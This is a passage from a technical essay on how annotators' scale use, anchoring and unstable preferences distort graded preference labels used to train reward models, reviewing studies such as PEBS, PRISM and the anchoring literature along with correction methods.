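If different people rate the two responses, their shifters no longer cancel. Each person's shifter has a standard deviation of 7.9, so the difference between two people's shifters has a standard deviation of about 11. If one response is truly 5 points better, this difference alone would reverse the order about a third of the time. If it is truly 20 points better, the order would reverse about 4% of the time. Developers should therefore have the same person rate all the responses to a prompt.

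Differences in stretchers average out if they have nothing to do with what people prefer or which prompts they label. Otherwise, people with large stretchers have too much influence. Benjamin and colleagues derive the resulting bias for average well-being, and the same algebra applies to gaps between responses. If the average stretcher is 1,

$$\text{average stated gap} = \text{average true gap} + \text{Cov}(\text{stretcher}, \text{true gap})$$

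Suppose the emphatic annotator prefers a concise response by 20 points and the cautious one prefers a detailed response by 20. Their preferences should cancel out, but the annotators report gaps of 30 and 10, so the concise response wins by an average of 10 points. If emphatic annotators label most of one kind of prompt, preferences on those prompts will also look too strong compared with preferences on other kinds.

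A graded comparison has an extra problem. The annotator gives only one label, so there is no second answer from which to subtract their shifter:

$$\text{stated strength} = a + b \times \text{true strength} + \text{error}$$

Here the shifter $a$ is a habit of using strong or weak words. An annotator with a shifter of 1 and a stretcher of 1 would turn true strengths of 1 and 3 into 2 and 4, and dividing the labels by a constant can't restore the original ratio.

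Developers can randomize the order of the responses so that a tendency to favour the first one averages out. This doesn't work for a habit of using strong words, because someone with that habit will use them whichever response they prefer. Two ratings by the same person therefore have an advantage over one graded comparison, although they also contain two errors instead of one.

The advantage disappears when ratings pile up at the end of the scale. Suppose two responses have true values of 80 and 95. An annotator with a shifter of 15 would rate them 95 and 110, but the scale stops at 100, so the gap shrinks from 15 to 5. The shifter no longer cancels, and a linear correction can't recover the missing 10 points because many different judgements end up as 100. Benjamin and colleagues avoided most of this by choosing calibration questions without extreme answers. A developer comparing two very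 good models can't easily do the same, since both responses may deserve a high rating.

Binary choices avoid the effects of shifters and stretchers on stated strength, but annotators still differ in how reliably they choose the better response. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model by a number $s$ that depends on information about the annotator:

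$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(r_A-r_B)}}$$

With a reward difference of 1, an annotator with $s = 0.5$ would choose the better response 62% of the time, and one with $s = 1.5$ would choose it 82% of the time. The multiplier measures how consistently an annotator chooses, not how they use words, although it resembles a stretcher in the formula. A careful expert might have a high $s$ and still write "slightly better" for almost everything.

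### Evidence from ratings of model responses

Annotators differ in how they use rating scales. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated the behaviour of simulated robots. On one task, each person used 6.2 different rating levels on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The paper warns that comparing raw ratings between these annotators may be inappropriate.

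For language models, the most detailed test comes from Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored model responses from 0 to 100. The method has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a line that predicts their scores from the rewards.
3. Move each rater's line towards the average line, especially if the rater has given few scores.

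The third step is called shrinkage. It prevents the method from drawing strong conclusions about someone from a few unusual scores. For the slope of the line, the formula is

$$b_{\text{adjusted}} = \omega b_{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)b_{\text{average}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and $V$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimated slope. Raj adjusts the offset, which is the height of the line, in the same way.

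Suppose the average slope is 1, a rater's own estimated slope is 1.6, and $\tau^2$ is 0.09. With five ratings, $V$ might be 0.36, so $\omega$ is 0.2 and the adjusted slope is 1.12. With 45 ratings, $V$ would fall to about 0.04, and the adjusted slope would be 1.42.

Raj fitted the lines for 1,394 raters, then tested the predictions on scores he had left out of the fitting. The table gives the typical size of a mistake (the root mean squared error) in points on the 100-point scale.

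| Method | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Giving each rater a separate line with shrinkage lowers the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everyone. This starts to help once a rater has given about five scores, whereas separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 to do as well as the single line. But an error of 23 points is still large, so separate lines explain only a modest part of the differences in people's scores.

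The method also left the accuracy of predicted choices unchanged at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of responses. Benchmarks like RewardBench therefore can't detect whether such a correction helps.

The 8.6% also overstates how much the method helps with strength of preference. Raj reduced the error by 7.5% when he adjusted only the offsets, but by 0.7% when he adjusted only the slopes. Most of the benefit comes from learning how high each person's scores usually are, and that usual level would cancel when one of a person's ratings is subtracted from another. This pattern may not hold for other datasets. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, either adjustment alone made predictions worse, but the two together reduced the error by 9.7%.

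A rater's slope in PEBS may also differ from their stretcher. Someone who uses the whole scale but disagrees with the reward model will have a slope near zero. Raj reports that differences in slope on PRISM mostly reflect differences in raters' values. If a developer divided scores by these slopes as if they were stretchers, the correction would magnify the scores of people who disagree with the majority. Calibration questions avoid this problem to the extent that everyone agrees on the answers.

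The results also depend on the reward model. In a test on coherence ratings from HelpSteer2, the error fell by 42% with a reward model based on Phi-3-medium-14B, but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. These tests grouped ratings by prompt instead of by annotator, so they aren't direct evidence about how individual people use the scale. On PRISM and PluriHarms, the method reduced the error with all three reward models that Raj tried.

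The most relevant failure for graded comparisons is on MultiPref, a dataset whose preference labels are ordinal. Raj's formula predicted from the variation between annotators that the error would fall by 18%, but it fell by only 0.5%. He attributes the mismatch to the statistical model, which assumes continuous scores. A correction that works on a scale from 0 to 100 may therefore do almost nothing when annotators choose from a handful of grades.

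Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and train new language models with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. It's hard to know how much the correction contributed to these large gains, because a correction with a positive slope can't change which response in a rater's pair has the higher reward. Some of the improvement may come from replacing inconsistent human labels with the reward model's own, which a developer could do without correcting for scale use.

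### Dividing by each annotator's standard deviation

The usual correction is simpler than PEBS. *QoNext* (2025) collected 15,768 ratings of model outputs from over 70 people, on a scale from 1 to 5, then subtracted each person's average rating and divided by that person's standard deviation. The resulting z-scores have the same average and spread for everyone. Whitfill and Slocum similarly divide by each annotator's standard deviation, since people may also differ in how they use dollars.

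Ignoring error, the standard deviation of an annotator's stated gaps is their stretcher times the standard deviation of the true gaps. Dividing therefore gives

$$\frac{b \times \text{true gap}}{b \times \text{SD of true gaps}} = \frac{\text{true gap}}{\text{SD of true gaps}}$$

The correction removes the effect of an annotator stretching the scale, as intended, but it also makes the measured size of each true gap depend on which other gaps the annotator saw. The table shows one case where the correction works and one where it doesn't.

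| Annotator | Stretcher | True gaps | Stated gaps | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 | 1.2, 2.4, 3.7 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 10, 20, 30 | 5, 10, 15 | 1.2, 2.4, 3.7 |
| Carl | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.2, 2.4, 3.7 |

Ana and Ben saw equally large differences, so dividing removes only the effect of Ben's small stretcher. Carl uses the scale as Ana does, but he labelled pairs with small differences, so dividing makes his trivial improvements look as important as her large ones. Benjamin and colleagues object to standardizing each person's answers because it removes real differences along with differences in scale use.

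Assigning prompts at random reduces the problem, because each annotator sees a similar mixture of large and small differences. Any remaining difference in the spread of their ratings comes from how they use the scale, error, or how much they care. How much they care is worth keeping if the developer wants to know the annotators' own preferences, but it may be an inconsistency to remove if they are applying the developer's guidelines.

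Another difficulty is that response error also increases an annotator's standard deviation. Suppose two annotators both have stretchers of 1 and see true gaps with a standard deviation of 20, but the careful one's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the careless one's have a standard deviation of 30. Their stated gaps will have standard deviations of about 22 and 36. Dividing by those standard deviations turns a true gap of 20 into 0.89 for the careful annotator and 0.55 for the careless one. Giving careless people less weight may be useful, but it doesn't correct for differences in how people use the scale.

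The method also needs enough labels. For roughly bell-shaped data, the relative error in a standard deviation estimated from $n$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 24% for 10 labels and 10% for 50. The stretchers in the well-being survey had a standard deviation of about 30% of their average, so with 10 labels the method could introduce nearly as much variation as it removes.

Developers should avoid subtracting an annotator's average strength from graded comparisons, because this can reverse preferences. If an annotator's grades are 1, 1, 1 and 3, the average is 1.5, and subtracting it gives −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. The three slight preferences would then favor the response the annotator liked less. Subtracting the average is safe for ratings of single responses, since the difference between two responses rated by the same person stays the same.

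*ReasonEdit* (2026), a paper on evaluating edited images, replaces each rating from 1 to 5 with its percentile among that annotator's own ratings. It then averages the percentiles across annotators and converts the result to a continuous score for training. It uses percentiles rather than z-scores because ratings from 1 to 5 are discrete and don't follow a bell curve.

Percentiles don't depend on an annotator's shifter or stretcher, or on whether the steps are equal. But they force everyone's ratings into almost the same distribution, so they can't help Carl. They also measure the distance between two ratings by how many other ratings lie between them. If an annotator gives most responses a 3, a response rated 4 will look far better than one rated 2, even if the two differ only slightly.

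### Calibrating annotators

A developer could estimate scale use more directly by having all annotators rate a common set of response pairs. The pairs should cover the whole range from trivial to serious differences. They should resemble the real work, because about two fifths of the variation in scale use in the well-being survey was specific to the topic. The developer could then compare each person's strength ratings with the average for the same pairs to estimate both their stretcher and their habit of using strong or weak words.

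Benjamin and colleagues warn that correcting individual answers is unlikely to work with few calibration questions. Even with 18 questions, the typical standard error of a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, almost as large as the true variation between people. Dividing by such an imprecise estimate can badly distort an answer. For example, if someone's estimated stretcher is 0.2, a stated gap of 10 becomes 50.

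Shrinkage would limit the damage. With the survey's figures, $\omega$ is about 0.55, so the developer should move each estimated stretcher almost halfway back to 1. The estimate of 0.2 becomes 0.56, and the stated gap of 10 becomes 18. If $V$ is inversely proportional to the number of questions, raising $\omega$ to 0.8 would take nearly 60 questions. That is far too many for most surveys, but few for an annotator who labels thousands of pairs, so Prati's objection about cost is weaker here.

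The developer would need to repeat the calibration periodically, because annotators' habits can change. They should also set aside some of the common pairs and check whether the correction makes different annotators' strengths agree more closely on them. Subtracting an annotator's shift could push a weak preference below zero and reverse it, so the correction should change only the strength, not the annotator's choice.

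## How far does an irrelevant number pull a stated value or a grade?

Calibration can correct an annotator's usual way of using a scale. It can't correct for anchoring when a number on the screen pulls one answer towards it and leaves the next alone. (The anchoring vignettes used for calibration are unrelated, despite the name.)

According to Kahneman and colleagues, anchoring requires that a person be uncertain about the right answer and that something lead them to consider a particular number as a possible answer. The number can be obviously irrelevant. In one experiment they describe, people wrote down the last four digits of their social security number, said whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than that, and then estimated the number listed. The estimates correlated strongly with those four digits.

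Annotation often meets both conditions. Few people can be sure whether a response deserves a 68 or a 74, and the screen may show them a number or a preselected option before they decide.

Psychologists measure the size of the effect by giving one group a high anchor and another a low one:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{typical answer after high anchor} - \text{typical answer after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

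The index $\lambda$ is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if their answers move as far as the anchors do. Jacowitz and Kahneman, who proposed it in 1995, asked 20 factual questions, such as how long the Amazon is, and found a median $\lambda$ of 0.49.

### Anchors in payment questions

In *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998) compared factual questions with questions about payment. They asked visitors to a San Francisco museum whether they would pay a certain amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills, and then the most they would pay. Those first asked about $5 offered an average of $20.30, and those first asked about $400 offered $143.12. The index, calculated here from averages, is 0.31. Estimates of the height of the tallest redwood in California rose from 282 to 844 feet as the anchor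 rose from 180 to 1,200 feet, an index of 0.55.

The anchors also biased the yes-or-no answers upwards. Over five questions, two of them about payment, only 4.3% of people who saw no anchor gave a number above the highest anchor, but 21.6% of those asked about that anchor directly said it was too low. Low anchors had a smaller effect in the same direction. Without an anchor, 21.5% of answers fell below the low anchor, but only 15.8% of people asked about it said it was too high. For the two payment questions, the average inferred from yes-or-no answers was about four times the average people stated when they saw no anchor. Some economists attribute such gaps to better incentives for truthful answers in a referendum, but Green and colleagues also found a roughly threefold gap on the factual questions, where that explanation does not apply.

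Anchoring can also occur in a bidding game, in which an interviewer raises or lowers a price until the respondent's answer changes. Someone who finds any price from $30 to $90 acceptable may end up nearer $30 if the bidding starts there. Economists call this starting-point bias.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether anchors matter when people spend their own money. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The table shows the average maximum price for four of the products, with the students grouped into fifths by those two digits.

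| Social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Difference | Average wine | Rare wine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $7.45 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $3.09 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $15.82 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $5.54 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $29.46 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $9.64 |

The students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of all students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the level of the answers is partly arbitrary but their order makes sense.

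Students might still have been guessing at shop prices, so the next experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. In one, 132 students heard a 30-second sample and considered hearing it again, some for 10 cents, some for 50 cents and some with no price mentioned. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The averages were 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 after the high one and 44 without an anchor. The groups' prices didn't converge over nine rounds of pricing and listening. Every group asked for more money for longer sounds, but making the sound six times as long raised the average price only 2.3-fold.

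An auction didn't remove the anchor's effect either. Groups of six to eight students bid against each other to be paid for listening to the noise. Each group's bids converged over the rounds, but on a level that depended on the group's anchor. Annotators who all see the same suggested score could likewise agree closely because of the suggestion, so their agreement is poor evidence that it had no effect.

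The first anchor may also outlast later ones. In a further experiment, 44 students priced three different noises, each after considering a new amount. Half saw the amounts in rising order and half in falling order. These were their average prices, in cents:

| Amounts considered | First noise | Second noise | Third noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then 50, then 90 | 33.5 | 43.5 | 45.3 |
| 90, then 50, then 10 | 72.8 | 63.2 | 63.1 |

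By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three amounts. The group that started with 10 cents still asked for less than the other group, even though it had just considered 90 cents. The first score an annotator sees in a session may similarly influence the scores they give later.

Anchoring also occurs when no money is involved. In the last experiment, people chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would tolerate an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

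However, anchors did not detectably change how people compared the noise with other experiences. When 90 students ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, its rank was unrelated to their anchor. In the experiment with three noises, 72% of one group and 64% of the other preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise, a difference that could easily be chance. The samples are too small to rule out a modest effect, but the results suggest that anchors change the number people attach to an experience more than how they compare it with other experiences.

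### Have other researchers found the same effect?

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The high anchor raised the average price from 19.6 to 25.2 cents, a 29% increase compared with 50% in the original, and the effect was not statistically significant ($p = 0.253$). The increase also depended on counting any price above 100 cents as 101, as Ariely and colleagues had done. Without this adjustment, the averages were almost identical, at 27.9 cents after the low anchor and 27.8 after the high one. A closer comparison of the two experiments is impossible because the original data are lost.

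Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that this is not a failure to replicate. The new experiment was so imprecise that its results fit both no effect and a percentage effect much larger than the original. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. This criticism seems right. Maniadis and colleagues themselves caution against drawing conclusions from one small experiment, and they mainly argue that a surprising result needs several independent replications before anyone relies on it.

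The evidence that an irrelevant number shifts people's judgements is stronger for estimates of fact than for stated values. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that classic anchoring tasks have replicated well, including in a large project across many laboratories, while studies of preferences have had inconsistent results. Grading a response involves both kinds of judgement. Whether a proof is valid is a question of fact, but how much better it is than a clumsier valid proof is closer to a question of value.

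The largest meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 effect sizes from judgements of all kinds. On average, answers after high anchors exceed answers after low ones by 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a person who saw the high anchor would give a higher answer than a person who saw the low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect. The effect stays large after corrections for publication bias. But 94% of the variation between results reflects something other than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task, including grading.

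The meta-analysis found that anchoring effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was random, when it was on a different dimension from the answer, and when people saw it without having to compare it with anything. If this carries over to annotation, a task number or word count at the top of the screen is probably harmless. A suggested score meets none of these conditions, because it is not random, is on the same scale as the answer and invites comparison.

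Meta-analyses compare studies that differ in many ways at once. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem by varying the conditions experimentally, with 1,968 participants. Anchoring was stronger when people were under mental load and when the anchors were extreme. It was weaker when the anchor seemed less informative and when people received help resisting it. Paying for accuracy had little effect on anchoring, although the meta-analysis had linked incentives to smaller effects. A page break between the anchor and the question also had little effect.

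Telling people where a number came from may not reduce its pull. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (2023) describes an online experiment that gave some participants more information about how the anchor had been determined. The researchers expected this to weaken the anchor's effect on valuations, but it made the effect stronger.

The answer format may also matter. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, anchoring disappeared in two studies that replaced the usual typed number with a visual scale or a choice between two options, so that people could answer faster. This is encouraging for annotation, which often uses sliders and comparisons. But those studies were designed to test a theory of how people adjust from an anchor, and a score already marked on a slider could still act as an anchor.

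### Does an anchor cancel when one rating is subtracted from another?

Training uses differences between responses, so an anchor that raised every score by the same amount would do no harm. A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose an annotator's answer is a weighted average of the score $v$ they would have given anyway and the anchor $A$:

$$\text{stated score} = (1-\lambda)v + \lambda A$$

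Here $\lambda$ is the index from before. If the annotator rates two responses with different anchors, the gap between the ratings is

$$(1-\lambda)(v_1-v_2) + \lambda(A_1-A_2)$$

When both ratings have the same anchor, the second term is zero, so the gap between the annotator's ratings shrinks but keeps its direction. When the anchors differ, the second term adds a gap unrelated to the responses. The table shows both cases for two responses that would have received 60 and 70 without an anchor, with $\lambda = 0.3$.

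| Anchors | First rating | Second rating | Gap in favour of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 50 for both | 57 | 64 | 7 |
| 80, then 40 | 66 | 61 | −5 |

A shared anchor weakens the preference, while anchors that change from item to item can reverse it.

The payment experiments don't fit this model well. It predicts that students with high and low social security numbers would price the keyboard above the trackball by the same number of dollars, but the difference grew from about $7 in the lowest fifth of numbers to $29 in the highest. The ratio of the two prices hardly changed, going from 1.9 to 2.1. The anchor therefore seems to have changed people's stretchers more than their shifters. The pattern was stronger in the auction, where bidders with a low anchor asked for 43 cents more for the 60-second noise than for the 10-second one, and bidders with a high anchor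 asked for $1.64 more.

So an anchor doesn't necessarily cancel just because the answers are orderly. On a scale without an upper limit, an anchor shared by a whole session can change the unit people use to express differences. This is harmless if everyone in the dataset has the same anchor, but if two teams start from different examples, one team's preferences may count for several times as much as the other's. Dividing each annotator's answers by their standard deviation would remove much of that difference, if each annotator keeps the same anchor and the teams label similar prompts. Ratings from 0 to 100 have less room to stretch and may follow the weighted average more closely, but that is a guess.

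An anchor can distort trade-offs between prompts even if every annotator sees the same one, because it has more pull when people are less certain. In the metastudy, people who thought they knew more about the subject were less affected. Suppose that without an anchor, an annotator would score two essays and two answers about a rare disease, with a gap of 40 points in each pair. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 for the essays and 0.5 for the medical answers, the stated gaps will be 36 and 20. The reward model would then value the medical improvement at little more than half the essay improvement, only because the annotator was less sure of the medical scores.

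In a graded comparison, even a constant anchor still affects the label, as a shifter does. For example, a form that preselects "slightly better" for whichever response the annotator chooses would lead annotators to report strong preferences as weaker and could lead them to report very weak ones as stronger.

### What could act as an anchor for annotators?

The table applies this reasoning to five features of annotation. The last column is a prediction from the models above, not a measured result.

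| Possible anchor | Does it change from item to item? | Likely effect on strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Grade suggested by a model | yes | false differences that follow the model's errors |
| First response read | yes | a preference for the first or second position |
| Score of the previous item | yes | noise, or a bias if similar items follow each other |
| Starting position of a slider | usually not | gaps that are too small |
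| Worked examples in the instructions | no | a different unit for each set of instructions |

The best evidence concerns suggested labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled the themes of quotations from community discussions. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as plain text, as text that disclosed its source, or already highlighted among the answer options. Annotators tended to follow the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They also felt more confident but didn't work faster.

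Language models' measured performance rose when the researchers used these labels to evaluate them. A developer who shows annotators a model's grades and then measures the model's agreement with those annotators would make the same mistake.

Following a suggestion isn't always a bias, because a good suggestion contains information that a social security number does not. The students who annotated tweets and other posts in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many suggestions. For example, they changed 101 labels of "support" to say that the post was neutral or unrelated. But both studies used categories, where a wrong suggestion can be plainly wrong. A suggested grade of "much better" when "slightly better" would be more accurate is harder to reject, since the boundary between the two is vague. We might therefore expect grades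 to be more vulnerable than themes, though this is an inference. (Whether models that do the grading are themselves susceptible to anchors is a separate problem.)

The evidence on the order of the two responses is more reassuring. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model responses in several languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the responses swapped and found that human evaluators were over 90% consistent on average. In their graded comparisons, Wang and colleagues found a lean of 5.1 percentage points towards the second response. They suggest that the later response may make a stronger impression, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

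These studies mostly measure which response people choose. An even split between positions could hide two groups of annotators with opposite habits, and it doesn't show whether people say "much better" more readily when the better response comes second. That is easy to check in any dataset with random positions by comparing the average grade for wins in the first position with the average for wins in the second.

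Earlier items clearly affect ratings, but they don't always pull later ratings toward their own. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowd workers scored five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The worst items scored lower when they came later, and the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers seem to have scored cautiously at first, in case something more extreme was coming, and spread their scores more widely once they had seen the range. If an annotator labels programming prompts in the morning and poems in the afternoon, differences between poems may look larger for this reason alone.

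Ariely and colleagues found a similar pattern with longer noises. Students asked for an average of $5.16 to hear a 600-second noise when they priced it first, and $7.15 when they priced it after two shorter ones. For a 100-second noise, they asked for $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. The average prices of the two noises therefore differed by only $1.38 between students who priced each one first, but by more than $3 when the same students priced both, in either order.

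Neither experiment isolates the pull of the previous score. Earlier items can also make a later one seem less like them. The *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, on biases in crowdsourced data, illustrate this with workers searching for paella pans. An ordinary saucepan may seem relevant after several products that aren't kitchenware, although it wouldn't among real paella pans. This example is hypothetical and comes from a checklist, but it shows why a developer should not assume that a mediocre response will look worse after a terrible one.

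The case against slider positions and worked examples is inferred from the payment experiments. A slider that starts at 50 presents 50 as a possible answer, and someone who is unsure may not move it far. An example in which a minor factual error lowers a score from 90 to 60 presents two possible scores and a size for the gap between them. Unlike a social security number, an example is supposed to influence annotators. If every annotator sees the same examples on every prompt, and the examples describe differences accurately, they give everyone a common unit. Examples can distort scores if they cover only part of the scale or if different kinds of prompt come with different examples.

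### Remedies

Random order is the simplest precaution. Placing responses at random prevents a preference for one position from consistently favouring one model. Shuffling prompts separately for each annotator prevents the gradual widening of scores from favouring one kind of prompt. Individual labels are still affected, but the bias becomes noise. Developers can reduce the widening itself by first giving annotators practice items that cover the whole range of quality, since much of the widening seems to come from learning that range.

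Random starting positions may be worse for sliders than a fixed one. Suppose a comparison slider runs from −100 for "first much better" to 100 for "second much better", and $\lambda$ is 0.3. If the handle always starts at 0, every stated strength shrinks by 30%, which changes only the unit as long as $\lambda$ is the same for all prompts. If the handle starts at a random point, the stated strengths shrink by the same amount, and the starting position also adds noise with a standard deviation of about 17 points. A better design would show no handle until the annotator clicks on the scale, so that there is no starting number to influence the answer.

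Suggestions are harder to make safe. Given the results above, labelling them as AI output or moving them to an earlier page does not look promising. Hiding a suggestion until the annotator has recorded an answer would prevent it from influencing that answer. The developer should keep this first answer even if the annotator later revises it, because the revision may move towards the suggestion.

A weaker version is to show the suggestion late, but still before the annotator answers. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), estimates from people who saw an anchor before the relevant information were 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68% for people who saw it afterwards. The paper reports a standardized effect of 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8, so the size is uncertain. Ariely and colleagues also varied whether people heard the noise before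 or after seeing the anchor, and found that the order made no difference.

If a developer needs suggestions to save money, they can measure the pull by changing some of them at random. Suppose half the annotators see a suggested score of 80 for a set of responses and half see 60, and their average ratings are 74 and 66. Then $\lambda$ is 8/20, or 0.4. Under the weighted-average model, the developer can recover the score that annotators would have given without a suggestion:

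$$v = \frac{\text{stated score} - \lambda A}{1-\lambda}$$

Both groups give a value of 70. A third group that sees no suggestion would show whether the model is right, since its average should also be close to 70. The correction works better for averages than for single labels, because dividing by 0.6 makes every random error two thirds larger. The correction would fail if annotators followed good suggestions more closely than bad ones, as developers would hope they do.

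## Is there a stable strength of preference to measure?

Correcting for an anchor means estimating the score an annotator would have given without it, which assumes that such a score exists. But people may have no strength of preference until someone asks for it, and then make one up from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

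### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Some people may have no opinion to measure, a possibility the political scientist Philip Converse described in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). When the same Americans answered the same political questions two or four years apart, their answers on some issues looked almost random. Converse later called such opinions "non-attitudes", according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*. People with no opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

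Other political scientists thought he had gone too far. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* rejects the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, partly because people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude.

Psychologists have described a milder possibility, that people often form a preference while they are answering. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence for this. For example, people may choose one option but give a higher rating to the one they rejected. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeat other researchers' comparison of preferences to "the product of architecture" rather than of archaeology, meaning that people build their preferences instead of uncovering them.

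Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about what someone values. It reflects considerations the person cares about, but how much weight each one gets depends on what comes to mind. People are probably more likely to construct the strength of a preference on the spot than its order. An annotator may firmly prefer one of two poems without having considered whether it is better by 10 points or by 30. Nearly all the students in Ariely and colleagues' experiment valued the keyboard above the trackball, but how much they offered for either depended on their social security numbers.

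### Different scores for the same response

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in PRISM who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. Participants had rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. Out of 683 near-identical pairs rated by the same person, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 136. In 44 of these, the prompt, the response and the model were all exactly the same, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four types:

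| Type | Cases | Example of a response | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | a standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | a reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | agreement that no good person leads an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

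We can't tell from these 44 cases how common such behaviour is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their large gaps. The 136 pairs may not all be inconsistencies either, because only 65 of them had identical responses. In the other 71, the person may have had a good reason to give different scores.

The paper also states that the median participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated. This figure probably includes many pairs of different responses to the same prompt, which a consistent rater could score 15 points apart. A robustness check in an appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and finds 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM doesn't contain nearly that many repeated responses.

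Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, report a better estimate of how consistent people are, based on 44 cases, not selected for large gaps, in which one person rated identical responses to the same prompt. The median gap was 1 point and the average 5.8. In nearly all of these cases, different models had given the same answer to a single prompt, so the gaps show how precisely people use a slider more than how stable their views are over time. Kirk and colleagues suggest treating gaps smaller than 5 to 10 points as ties.

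The harm also depends on whether the two scores came from the same screen. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model side by side. Some of Ghafouri and colleagues' 44 cases may therefore be two copies of one response on a single screen, although the paper describes them as different occasions. A reward model would then be trained on a false gap between identical responses. If the scores came from different conversations, the harm could be much smaller. A greeting might get 100 next to three broken replies and 10 next to three charming ones, and the gaps within each screen could still be right. Strength of preference is the gap between responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure whether those gaps are stable.

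Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that sorting cases into types depends on judgement. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content. As evidence for their categories, they cite the fact that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. But they had used the content to help assign the categories, so this pattern is unsurprising. Inattention might be a simpler explanation for many of the cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and also occur among people who pass attention checks.

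### Different scores for the same request

Their second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings of prompts instead of responses. In it, 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where someone rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points.

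| Topic of the pair | Average for first wording | Average for second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
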